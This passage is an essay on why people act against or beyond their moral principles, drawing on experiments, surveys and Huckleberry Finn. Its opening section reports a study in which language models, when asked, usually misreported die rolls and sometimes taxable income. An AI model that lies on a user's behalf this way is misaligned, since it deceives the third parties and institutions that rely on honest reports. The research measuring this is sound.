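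In a supplementary experiment in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants could see how various agents had reported die rolls in the past and choose one to report for them. They showed a similar preference for dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest agent if it was a machine. Choosing from a record of past behaviour makes it harder to claim innocence than making a vague request does, because the record shows what the agent is likely to do.

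### Telling a machine what to report

In their main experiments, Köbis and colleagues had participants report ten die rolls that appeared on a computer screen. Each report paid one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. The actual rolls added up to 35 and the highest possible total was 60, so a participant could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. Some participants made the reports themselves, and others instructed a simple computer program in one of three ways.

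| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each of the ten rolls | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified what to report for each number from 1 to 6 | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Picked one of three sets of example reports: honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

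The first study had 597 participants, and those in the machine groups had to delegate. In the second, with 801 participants, delegation was optional, and the honesty rates among those who chose it were almost the same as in the first. The researchers think that people find lying morally uncomfortable, and that they can reduce this discomfort by getting a machine to cheat without telling it how. Someone who instructs the machine with rules has to write that a 1 should become a 6, while someone who uses the dial only has to show an interest in profit.

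The dial probably exaggerates the difference, however. It had seven positions, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest. People who set it at random would have chosen that position 14% of the time, which is close to the observed rate of honesty. Few participants probably chose at random, but the five middle positions made it easy to compromise, and any compromise counted as partial cheating. The differences remained when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls, but a middle setting inflates those too. A dial with only two positions would be a fairer test.

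Honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people had to write explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop, and vagueness also cannot explain it. Perhaps writing one false rule is easier than making several false reports in a row, or perhaps people feel less responsible for what a machine does even when they have told it exactly what to do.

About half of participants delegated to the machine whatever the method, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so when they could use examples or the dial, which offered better cover for cheating. People who chose to delegate were also no less honest than people who had to, which suggests that cheats had not sought out the machine. So participants seem to have taken advantage of a vague instruction when they had one without seeking it out. The researchers also asked about guilt and other moral feelings but found no clear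 pattern, so the idea that vague instructions make cheating feel better remains an inference from what people did.

### Human and machine agents

Instructions in ordinary language can be as vague as a dial or as explicit as a rule. In a third study, 390 participants each wrote instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot, again for reporting die rolls. By their own account, participants intended about 25% of the instructions to produce some cheating, which is about the same rate as with explicit rules and far lower than with the dial. They requested no more dishonesty from the chatbot than from the human.

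A fourth study replaced the dice task with declaring income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. This time, participants did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

The human and machine agents differed much more. When the instructions called for complete cheating, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although they earned a bonus for reporting what the writer wanted. Machines complied about 60% of the time in the tax study and 95% in the die-roll study. When instructed to report honestly, both humans and machines nearly always did.

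Delegating to a human therefore adds a second person who can refuse. In the die-roll study, 55 of the 390 writers (14%) wanted the machine to cheat completely. At these rates, human agents would have carried out roughly 14 to 22 of those 55 requests, and machines about 52.

The human agents in Hamman and colleagues' study seem to have had fewer scruples, since recipients often got close to nothing. But withholding money is different from lying, and it breaks no obvious rule in a game where the principal may keep it all. People may be willing to act selfishly, but not dishonestly, on someone else's behalf.

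The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 and 2024, so these compliance rates may not apply to current AI systems. Ending the request with a sentence that forbade misreporting under any circumstances reduced cheating much more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity did. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 usually cheated on the die rolls when asked to, unless the request included this ban.

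### What a vague instruction means

Suppose Marta turns the dial towards profit. She may not care whether the report is true, or she may want a false report without having to ask for one. She may also have assumed that the machine could increase profit within the rules. That would be a natural assumption if she had asked it to find a cheaper flight, but there is no honest way to earn more from reporting die rolls.

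Most participants probably weren't indifferent to honesty in general, since only about 5% took the extra cents when they reported the rolls themselves. Caring less about what a machine reports wouldn't explain why only about 25% cheated by writing rules while 85% cheated by turning the dial. Even allowing for the dial's awkward design, a good part of that gap probably comes from people who would accept a false report as long as they didn't have to spell it out. Nobody can tell from a single setting whether Marta is one of them.

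Written instructions have the same problem. Independent readers judged that 40% of the instructions in the die-roll study asked for some cheating, while the writers themselves put the figure at 25%. Some writers may have hinted at dishonesty and then denied it, perhaps even to themselves. Or the readers may have been too suspicious, since they knew that the task was a chance to cheat. GPT-4 classified 26% of the same instructions as asking for cheating, close to the writers' figure, but it could easily have missed hints that a person would catch, so its result does not rule out such hints.

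An experimenter could separate these motives by combining the two kinds of study. After setting the dial, participants could be allowed to preview the machine's report and correct it before it counted. Someone who is indifferent to honesty has no reason to avoid the preview and would leave a false report uncorrected. Someone who misunderstood the dial would correct a false report if she saw it. Someone who wants the money but doesn't want to ask for a lie would rather skip the preview. Since some people would skip it out of laziness, the experiment would also need a version like Exley and Kessler's, in which the profit goes to somebody else.

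Outside the laboratory, an agent who gets a vague instruction can ask what it means. If Marta's assistant asks whether to report a 6 when she rolled a 1, she has to approve the lie or give up the money. She may well say no, just as more people choose fairly when they can see the other person's payoff. But the question has changed her situation, because she can no longer profit from a lie without knowing about it. Her answer shows what she is willing to authorise openly, though she might still have preferred an assistant who didn't ask. This leaves open how much weight an AI system should give her answer compared with what she does when nobody asks.

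## Whether reflection and reminders bring conduct into line

A person whose conduct conflicts with her principle can remove the conflict by changing either one. Marta could start obeying the coin, or she could decide that a coin is a silly way to share out work. In Batson's mirror studies, people seemed to change their conduct when they had just read a standard of fairness and to change their principle when they had not, but the groups were tiny, and Defever found no effect of mirrors in a larger sample. Other researchers have studied professional ethicists, students who spent a class on one principle, and people who had just listed their own failures.

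### Professors of ethics

If thinking about ethics improves conduct, professional ethicists should behave better than their colleagues. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The detailed figures are in an earlier manuscript, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011).

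The two philosophers started from several simple views of what reflection does. It might lead people to moral truths and to act on them, in which case ethicists should behave better and more consistently than other professors. It might mainly supply excuses, in which case ethicists should also be unusually consistent, but only because they have adjusted their principles to fit their habits. It might have no effect. Or it might change people's minds about what is right but not their conduct, which would make ethicists less consistent than people who think about ethics less.

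Professors at universities in five US states rated various acts on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", then answered questions about their own conduct. For some topics the researchers also had direct evidence of conduct, from state voting records and from up to three e-mails they had sent the professors while posing as students.

| Conduct | Called it bad (ethicists / other philosophers / other professors) | Did it (same order) |
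|---|---|---|
| Regularly eating the meat of mammals | 60% / 45% / 19% | 37% / 33% / 45% ate it at their last evening meal |
| Having no organ-donor symbol on one's driving licence | 60% / 56% / 42% | 32% / 35% / 31% had none |
| Being in touch with one's mother less than once a month | 73% / 74% / 71% | 11% / 12% / 5% |
| Not consistently answering students' e-mails | 83% / 83% / 85% | About 37% / 40% / 37% of the test e-mails got no answer |

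On organ donation, philosophers had stricter principles than other professors but were no more likely to be donors. The results on charity were similar. Only 9% of ethicists thought that the typical professor need not give anything, compared with about a quarter of other philosophers and about a quarter of professors outside philosophy. Among those who named a figure above zero, ethicists said on average that the typical professor should give 5.9% of income, and the other two groups said 4.8%. But ethicists who gave to charity reported giving 3.7%, almost the same as the 3.6% that professors outside philosophy reported. Other philosophers reported 2.6%.

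People's judgment that something was wrong sometimes did not predict their conduct. Professors who thought it bad to neglect students' e-mails answered 63% of the test messages, compared with 61% for those who did not. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student e-mail and had received all three test messages, only 31% had answered all three. Some later explained that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised.

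The survey's best-known example, eating meat, is less clear than it looks. 37% of ethicists had eaten meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of professors outside philosophy. The difference could be due to chance, and it is also about as large as one would expect if ethicists acted on their principles as much as other people do. Among professors outside philosophy, 23% of those who called eating meat bad had eaten it at that meal, compared with 51% of the rest. If 60% of them had called it bad, as ethicists did, and those two rates had stayed the same, about 34% would have eaten meat. Ethicists were also more likely to say that they ate no mammal meat (27%, compared with 20% of other philosophers and 13% of other professors).

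People in every group probably understated how much meat they ate. Of those who claimed to eat meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the previous evening, when at most about 14% should have if their answers were accurate. The comparison with other philosophers also casts doubt on the idea that specialising in ethics changes a person's diet, since those philosophers condemned meat less often than ethicists did but had eaten it no more often.

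The survey shows that counting people who break their own principles can be misleading. About 16% of all the ethicists both called eating meat bad and had eaten it the evening before, compared with about 4% of professors outside philosophy. By that count ethicists were four times as inconsistent, although they ate no more meat. Their count was higher because more of them thought eating meat was bad.

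Across all the topics, the correlation between what professors called good or bad and what they did was 0.16 for ethicists and 0.15 for each of the other groups. This counts against the idea that reflection mostly produces excuses. If people have to think in order to go easy on themselves, as the digit-memory experiments suggested, professional thinkers might have been especially good at relaxing their standards to suit their habits. Instead, they had adopted standards on meat, organ donation and charity that were harder to meet.

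None of this is an experiment, however, so Schwitzgebel and Rust had to assume that, without reflection, ethicists would have been much like their colleagues. If people worried about their own conduct tend to go into ethics, reflection might have raised their behavior to the average, and the survey results would look the same.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. *Why do ethicists eat their greens?* reports that their results were almost the same, except that ethicists there were more likely than other professors to be vegetarian. The paper considers a dozen explanations of why meat might be an exception and finds three plausible at this stage, including emotional support for giving up meat and people's perception of what they would lose by it.

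### A class on the ethics of meat

Researchers can assign students to ethics classes, which they can't do with careers in ethics. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, looked for direct evidence that ethics teaching changes what students do and found two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect, but they were too few to support any conclusion.

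*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half of the students read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional film about factory farming. The others did the same with an argument for giving to charity. The researchers then obtained records of the students' campus card purchases. Peter Singer, a well-known philosophical advocate of vegetarianism, and Bradford Cokelet expected the first group to buy less meat, whereas Schwitzgebel, with the ethics professors in mind, expected no detectable change.

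Contrary to Schwitzgebel's expectation, students bought meat less often after discussing it in class. Before the class, 52% of purchases of $4.99 or more contained meat, both in the group that would discuss meat and in the group that would discuss charity. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, so the drop came from many students cutting back a little. In a questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

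The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who taught the meat classes were vegetarians, so the students may have responded more to the teacher than to the argument. The researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, where about the same share of each group bought something without meat (18 of 185 students in the meat group and 18 of 188 in the charity group). But students used so few vouchers that this test could easily have missed an effect of five or six percentage points.

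A second experiment, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), addressed some of these doubts. Most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians, and half of the classes watched the film while the other half only read and talked. Meat purchases fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases, but did not fall similarly among 226 students who had not taken the classes. The drop was about the same whether or not the teaching assistant was vegetarian. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the purchase records covered only 113 of the 730 students in the classes, but the researchers had registered their main tests in advance.

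The evidence is less clear on how long such changes last. The Riverside records cover several weeks to a few months, and the effect showed no sign of fading in the 2020 data. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues at Occidental College, where economics students heard about meat's effects on the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

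In the second Riverside experiment, students' opinions changed more than their purchases. The share who called factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, but 35% of the larger purchases made afterwards by students who held this view still contained meat. Although students bought less meat overall, the class may therefore have increased the amount bought by people who thought it wrong. That amount would have stayed the same if the 37% who condemned meat beforehand had bought it in about 51% of their larger purchases, as often as the average student, but they probably bought it less often.

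The students' opinions also don't explain their purchases well. In the first experiment, the correlation between condemning factory-farmed meat and buying less meat was only 0.13. In the second, opinions became stricter by about as much whether or not students saw the film. But meat's share of larger purchases fell from 51% to 37% among students who saw it, and only from 50% to 47% among those who didn't. The samples were small, and when the researchers counted purchases of every size, meat's share also fell among students who hadn't seen the film. Still, the footage may have put some students off meat without changing what they thought about it.

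Students also seem to have influenced one another. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39% did. The share ranged from 5% in one classroom to 79% in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. About three quarters of those who later said they had pledged also said they had kept the pledge.

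Social influence might also explain why a single class changed students when years of reflection had apparently not changed ethicists. Ethicists eat with colleagues from other fields and may eat as they do, whereas a class can change a student's idea of what other students think. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also mention that ethicists may have made whatever change they were going to make while they were still students. That would explain why they now eat like other philosophers, who presumably took similar courses. It would not explain why they would eat like professors who never studied philosophy, though it isn't certain that the two groups eat similar amounts of meat.

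In the charity classes, by contrast, students who had read Singer's argument against spending money on luxuries were less inclined than students who had discussed meat to say they would avoid such spending. They might have been reacting against Singer's demand. Franz (2021), in *Is Applied Ethics Morally Problematic?*, lists "moral backfiring" among the risks when ethicists criticise common practices. The students might also have realised how much they would have to give up, since Singer's examples of luxury include ordinary restaurant meals. The researchers did not report whether these students spent any less.

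### Reminding people of a principle

Briefly reminding people of principles they already accept takes much less time than presenting an argument in an hour-long class. A 2008 experiment by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely seemed to show that such reminders improve behavior. It was meant to test the theory that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, which is close to Batson's picture of the private hypocrite. On this theory, anything that makes people think about honesty should make them cheat less.

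In one experiment, participants first tried to list either ten books they had read in high school or the Ten Commandments. They then had four minutes to find pairs of numbers that added up to exactly 10 in a series of grids. Two people, drawn at random, would receive $10 for each grid they said they had solved. Some participants tore out the sheet, kept it and reported their own score, so nobody could check. Among them, those who had listed books claimed an average of 4.22 solved grids, and those who had listed commandments claimed 2.77. Participants who had to hand in their work solved about 3.1, so trying to recall the commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating.

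Twenty-five laboratories later repeated the experiment with 5,786 participants, following a plan that the original researchers had approved. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) report in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* that the effect did not reappear. In the main analysis, which used the 19 laboratories that met its inclusion criteria, people who could cheat claimed 0.11 more grids after listing commandments than after listing books. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which excludes anything close to the original drop of 1.45. The result did not depend on how religious the participants were.

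That settles the matter for the 2008 finding, but not for reminders in general, because there was hardly any cheating for a reminder to prevent. Among people who had listed books, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, and that difference might be due to chance. Perhaps the money was too little to tempt them. With two winners among the 200 or more people at each laboratory, an extra grid was worth less than ten cents on average.

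Participants in the coin-flip studies faced more temptation, and the statement about fairness in their instructions was a kind of reminder. The studies had no comparison group that tossed the coin without reading the statement, so its effect is unknown, but Defever's override rate of about 0.4 shows that it didn't stop everyone from overriding the coin.

### Confronting people with their own failures

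The psychologists Elliot Aronson, Carrie Fried and Jeff Stone developed a procedure, known as induced hypocrisy, that asks participants about their own lapses, which the grid experiment did not do. A participant first argues publicly for a standard she already accepts, then recalls occasions when she failed to meet it. In theory, either step alone causes little discomfort, but the two together make her uncomfortable. Because she has just argued for the standard, she should then find it easier to change her conduct than to take back her words.

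Their first study, in 1991, concerned condoms. Most students at the time thought people should use them to prevent AIDS, but many did not use them consistently. Students who recorded a speech in favour of condoms, supposedly for a high-school audience, and also listed their own past failures to use them expressed stronger intentions to do so. People can state an intention without acting on it, so in 1994 Stone, Aronson and others gave students a chance to buy condoms in private with the money they had just earned by taking part.

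| What students did first | Bought condoms |
|---|---|
| Gave the speech and recalled their own failures | 83% |
| Only recalled their failures | 50% |
| Only gave the speech | 33% |
| Only read information about AIDS | 44% |

The 72 students were split into four groups of about 18, so roughly 15 of the 18 who had both spoken up for condom use and recalled their own failures bought condoms. The comparison with the other three groups combined is fairly convincing. The comparison with students who had only recalled their failures is weaker, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Speaking up for the standard did not help by itself, perhaps because students who had just made a good speech about condoms felt they had already done enough.

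These students had merely fallen short of a standard, often through embarrassment or in the heat of the moment, and the experimenters led them to notice. This is not hypocrisy in Batson's sense, because the students need not have wanted to look better than they were. But their response bears on what Batson's participants wanted. The purchases were private, so the students were not simply trying to impress the experimenters. They may have cared about the standard for its own sake or wanted to stop feeling like hypocrites.

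In a later experiment, Stone and his colleagues gave some students only an unrelated way to feel better about themselves, donating to a project for the homeless, and most donated. When students could either donate or buy condoms, most bought condoms. So people in this position will accept a general boost to their self-image if that is all they can get, but they would rather correct the specific failure. That preference is hard to explain if all they want is to think well of themselves.

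People do not always close the gap between their principles and their conduct. Fried applied the same procedure to recycling and found that participants became less favourable to it when she identified them with their past failures instead of letting them keep those failures private. People can no longer deny a failure once others know about it, and the easiest way to live with that may be to decide that the standard matters less. Some of Batson's participants seem to have loosened their standards in a similar way in front of the mirror.

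A 2019 meta-analysis by Daniel Priolo and colleagues pooled three decades of these experiments and found that, overall, induced hypocrisy changes people's intentions and behaviour. The average may overstate the true effect, since many of the experiments were small and small studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. The failed replication of the Ten Commandments experiment is a reason to be cautious about any famous result from a few dozen students, and the condom study would benefit from a similar test in many laboratories.

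### Imagining the other person's place

People often respond to a child's unfairness by asking, "How would you like it?" In 2003, Batson and colleagues tested whether this approach works on adults dividing tasks between themselves and a stranger.

In the first experiment, participants faced the same choice of tasks as in the coin-flip studies. Some first imagined themselves in the stranger's place, which did little to make them fairer. Others imagined how the stranger would feel, and more of them gave the stranger the better task without flipping the coin, which was generous but not quite fair. Those in this second group who did use the coin were no more honest about the result.

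In the second experiment, participants would earn two tickets for each correct answer and the stranger would earn none, unless they switched to an arrangement in which each earned one. Only 38% of those who went straight to the decision switched, compared with 83% of those who first imagined themselves in the stranger's place.

The results may have differed because participants had more to learn from imagining the other person's position in the second experiment. When Marta and a stranger want the same task and neither has it yet, putting herself in the stranger's place teaches her only that she would like the better task, which she already knew. When she has the tickets and the stranger has none, she has to think about what it would be like to have nothing. The second experiment also made fairness easier, because participants could accept one ticket each without risking ending up with the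 dull task while the other person got everything. An experimenter could test which difference mattered by giving participants an advantage that they could share fairly only by tossing a coin for all of it.

### When conduct changed and when principles did

People changed their conduct most reliably when they could act on a principle soon, in one obvious way and without giving up much. A student who had just discussed factory farming could buy a cheese quesadilla at lunch. Participants in the condom study could buy condoms before they left, and Batson's participants could share the tickets by choosing a different arrangement. The condom study's participants had also just thought about their own failures, and Batson's about someone who would lose by their choice. Only the meat experiments tracked conduct in ordinary life, where the change was modest and may not have lasted.

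When people heard a good argument, their principles changed, usually becoming stricter. This can leave people further from their own standards than before, as seems to have happened with ethicists who write about charity but give about as much as anyone else. Principles became more lenient when people had to admit a failure, as in Fried's recycling study, and perhaps when a principle demanded a great deal, as with Singer's argument about luxuries.

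Listing the Ten Commandments did not noticeably change people's conduct, although few were cheating in the first place. Professors' views about student e-mails also had no apparent effect on how many they answered. Almost all of them already agreed that they should answer, so arguments could have done little to make their principles stricter. Showing each professor the messages they had missed, preferably in private, might increase replies more than arguing would.

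## When people act better than their principles

Most of the people described so far who broke a principle behaved worse than it required, but people can also behave better than their principles. Someone may say that she would turn a stranger away, or believe that she ought to betray a friend, and then not do it. An observer who always trusted her words over her conduct would then be relying on the worse of the two.

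### Serving guests and refusing them by letter

In the early 1930s the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere spent two years driving around the United States with a Chinese couple. Prejudice against Chinese people was widespread, and LaPiere expected hotels and restaurants to turn his companions away often. The three of them visited 251 establishments, and only one refused to serve them.

Six months later, LaPiere wrote to all of these places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race". They could answer yes, no, or that it depended on the circumstances. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no. He also wrote to places the couple had not visited and got similar answers, so the visits probably had not caused the refusals.

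The contradiction holds even though only about half of the establishments replied. Only one place had refused the couple, so at least 117 of the 118 that wrote "no" had served them. Even if every place that ignored the letter would have said yes, nearly half of the 251 had served the couple and then said they would refuse such guests.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. If a manager had a rule that a desk clerk never applied, neither of them necessarily acted against their own principles. LaPiere waited six months before writing so that people would forget the visit. Some places may have changed owners or policies in that time, though it is very unlikely that 117 of them changed in the same direction.

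The couple also arrived neatly dressed, smiling and with a white American, whereas the letter asked about Chinese people in general. The white companion may well have mattered. The Society for Commercial Archeology describes a 1939 trade journal that asked owners of roadside lodgings what they would do if a white family arrived with a black maid. Three of the seven who replied would not accept black guests under any circumstances, so the other four would presumably have made some exceptions. One of the three, in New Mexico, said he also had a strict rule against Chinese guests.

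LaPiere himself blamed the questionnaire. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes his remark that social attitudes are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation". Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later readers misunderstood him. LaPiere defined a person's true attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so he found a gap between attitudes and questionnaire answers, not between attitudes and behaviour.

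On that reading, the owners did not betray a principle when they served the couple, because they had never really held one. But their "no" could still have done harm, since a Chinese family who wrote ahead for a room might have received the same answer and stayed away. Serving the couple is also weak evidence of goodwill, because turning away paying customers face to face loses money and may cause a scene.

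### Predicting one's own dishonesty

People can also underestimate how well they will behave. Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, gave students at the University of Toronto 15 tedious sums and promised them $5 for getting at least ten right. Because of a supposed software fault, pressing the space bar would reveal the answer, and the students thought nobody could tell whether they had pressed it. A second group saw the same sums one at a time but only said whether they would look at each answer.

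Students who took the test looked at an average of 0.96 answers, while those who only imagined taking it predicted they would look at 4.82. The comparison included 39 people, and the predictions varied so widely that some students must have expected to cheat on most of the sums and others on no more than two.

Teper and her co-authors think the students failed to foresee how they would feel. Sensors showed that students with a real chance to cheat were more aroused than those who only imagined having one. Their hearts contracted more strongly and their palms sweated more often. A third group did the sums with no chance to cheat. Their hearts reacted less than the tempted students' did, but their sweating did not differ significantly, so some of the arousal may have come from doing arithmetic. More arousal was correlated with less cheating, but that correlation appears to combine real cheating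 with predicted cheating. If it does, the difference between the two groups could produce the correlation on its own.

The feeling might have been guilt, but it might also have been fear of getting caught. The students were still wearing electrodes, after all, and had only the experimenter's word that the recording had stopped. (It had not.)

Bø and Sjåstad, of the Norwegian School of Economics, repeated the experiment online in preregistered studies, first released as the preprint *Revisiting the Moral Forecasting Error* (2023). In the version published a year later, they report that people again cheated much less than others predicted they themselves would. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations in an experiment with 1,839 Canadians and 0.72 in one with 1,381 Americans, compared with 0.98 in the original. So the effect is real for this task, and electrodes can't fully explain it.

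But it did not carry over to a different task. In a "mind game", a person typically thinks of an outcome, such as one side of a die, then sees the roll and reports whether she had guessed it. Predicted and actual cheating hardly differed (a correlation of 0.03, where 0 means no association). Some people win such a game honestly, which makes any difference harder to see, but 0.03 is very close to zero.

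Fear of detection would explain this fairly well. A computer can record a key press, even if the instructions say it won't, but it can't record what somebody was thinking. Looking up an answer may also feel more like cheating than misreporting a thought does. An experimenter could separate these explanations by using the same sums but printing the answers on a sealed sheet that participants took home and destroyed.

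Bø and Sjåstad also found that people expected much more cheating from others than from themselves. Someone can therefore underestimate her own honesty and still consider herself more honest than other people. An attempt to correct people's predictions about themselves made no difference.

These results seem to conflict with Batson's, in which people behaved worse than they said was right. Teper and her co-authors suggest that emotion can make people behave better or worse, and that the situations Batson created may have aroused feelings that undermine moral behaviour. Batson also asked people what was most moral, whereas the Toronto students predicted what they would do. A student who expects to cheat may still think cheating is wrong, so if she then acts honestly, she has behaved better than she predicted but not necessarily better than her principles.

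### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

The standard philosophical example of someone who acts better than his principles is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, a boy of 13 or 14 who grows up in Missouri when slavery is legal there. Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience starts to torment him because he believes he is helping to steal from Miss Watson, who has never harmed him. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim.

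As Huck sets off, Jim calls him the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. Two men hunting for runaways then ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. Afterwards he concludes that he is too weak to do right.

Huck's failure to turn Jim in is weakness of will by Davidson's definition, since Huck acts against his own judgment. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, meaning one whose principles Bennett himself deeply disapproves of. He points out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Huck has only a feeling against it, which he never turns into an argument. It does not occur to him that nobody can own a person, or that he might revise his morality instead of failing to live up to it.

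Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who told his generals that they had seen hundreds of corpses lying together and had remained "decent fellows". Himmler seems to have felt some sympathy for his victims and to have thought it his duty to overcome it. Helping him live up to his principles would have meant helping him commit mass murder.

Bennett's third case involves no conflict between principle and pity. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards held that sinners deserve eternal torture and that the saved will rejoice to see it, and Bennett suspects that he felt little pity for them. Someone like this might score zero on either of the usual measures of hypocrisy, but few people would want him as a model of a consistent life.

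### Good reasons that a person does not recognise

If Huck was merely too soft-hearted to watch someone suffer, he was lucky that this led him to do the right thing. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly thinks he may deserve more credit. In her view, people deserve praise for a right act if they do it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not they know that those are moral reasons.

She illustrates this with two other cases. Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business, so he does the right thing but deserves no praise for it. Some of the hotel owners who served LaPiere's companions may have been like him. In the second case, an extremist named Ron wants to kill a woman but refrains because she is Jewish and he thinks it is wrong to kill Jews, though not other people. Ron sincerely wants to do what is right, and he does it, but that is not enough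 to deserve praise, because his reason has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

Arpaly argues that it is not necessary either. On the raft Huck talks with Jim every day and finds that they share a language, superstitions and much of their knowledge. He never reflects on this, but he comes to see Jim as a person like himself, and even apologises to him, which his society would have found unthinkable. If that perception makes him reluctant to betray Jim, he acts for a good reason while believing that he has none. Arpaly calls this inverse akrasia, after the Greek term for weakness of will. She thinks it is common, and mentions a student who carries *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his classmates.

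Some philosophers go further and say that such conduct reveals who a person really is. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a family of these views, according to which people are responsible for whatever expresses their true values, whether or not they endorse those values. But it concludes that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will should stop talking about real selves. That seems sensible in Huck's case, because his loyalty to Jim and his belief in slavery are both his, and one can admire the loyalty without calling the belief unreal.

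### Why sympathy needs correcting

Huck's solution is to give up on morality and do whatever "come handiest at the time". Bennett thinks this is a mistake, even for a boy with kind feelings and cruel principles. Sympathy comes and goes, and principles can guide a person when she is angry, depressed or self-absorbed. Strong sympathy can also be wrong. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor may have to hand the child over despite her sympathy. Bennett wants people to test their principles against their sympathies, but he refuses to give sympathy a "blank cheque".

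The rest of Twain's novel strengthens the case against sympathy. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points to the final chapters. After slave hunters catch Jim, Huck's friend Tom Sawyer turns the rescue into a game. For three weeks the boys leave Jim locked in a cabin they could easily open, and fill it with rats, snakes and spiders. When Jim bites on a piece of brass they have hidden in his food and damages his teeth, Huck is pleased with how well the trick worked.

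Even on the raft, Huck's sympathy is selective. When Jim talks of having someone steal his children out of slavery, Huck feels sorry for their owner, a man he has never met, but expresses no sympathy for the children. Clarke concludes that Huck's bad morality has shaped his feelings, so Huck cannot rely on them to correct it. Clarke cites work by Paul Bloom, Jesse Prinz and others, who argue that prejudice shapes ordinary empathy and makes it a poor guide to consistent moral behaviour. On this view, Huck needed to think consciously about whether slavery was wrong.

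Clarke also doubts that anyone can tell why Huck lied to the slave hunters. Huck may have come to see Jim as a full person, or he may have thought only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves. The second reading would explain the lie equally well and the later cruelty much better. Clarke argues that on this reading Huck earns no praise by Arpaly's standard, but that may be too strict. Hard labour far from his family would have been terrible for Jim, which is part of why handing him over would have been wrong. If that prospect moved Huck at all, he was responding to a good reason, though he had grasped only part of what made it wrong.

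Sympathy and principle conflict more mildly in the coin-flip studies when a participant gives away the better task without having lost the toss. This departs from the fair procedure but wrongs nobody, because she gives up only her own chance. If Marta had to divide the tasks between two strangers and favoured the one who looked sadder, the other could fairly complain. A coin toss is useful in that case because the result doesn't depend on how Marta feels.

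### What Huck shares with the coin-flip cheat

If Marta overrides her coin out of weakness of will rather than hypocrisy, she and Huck have done the same kind of thing. Each accepts a rule, knows what it requires, and fails to follow it. A researcher who compared their judgments with their decisions would record a gap for both.

Marta breaks her rule for a raffle ticket, and a stranger gets the dull task. Huck breaks his to protect Jim, though he gains nothing for himself and risks the contempt of everyone he knows. His lie harms a slave owner, but she has no just claim to Jim. Marta's rule of giving each person an even chance is also a decent way to share out work, while Huck's rule treats a man as stolen goods.

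An observer could not tell from guilt or excuses whether Huck or Marta had acted well. The cheats in Batson's 2002 study gave themselves middling marks for morality, while Huck, who looks for an excuse and finds none, would probably have given himself the lowest mark. If the observer took remorse as a sign that the person should have followed the rule, she would do more to help Huck betray Jim than to make Marta honest.

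Asking people to commit in advance, as a binding coin toss does, would not help either, because Huck was sincere. Once he had decided to report Jim, he felt "light as a feather", and he might well have accepted an offer at that moment to make the decision final.

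## What behaviour and words can reveal about a person's values

Mark Twain tells his readers what Huck is thinking, but someone who watches Marta has only her conduct and her words, and both are ambiguous. If she tosses coins, sometimes ignores the result when she loses, and calls a toss fair, she may value fairness but have a weak will, or she may value only looking fair, and watching more tosses may never show which.

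### Many sets of values fit the same behaviour

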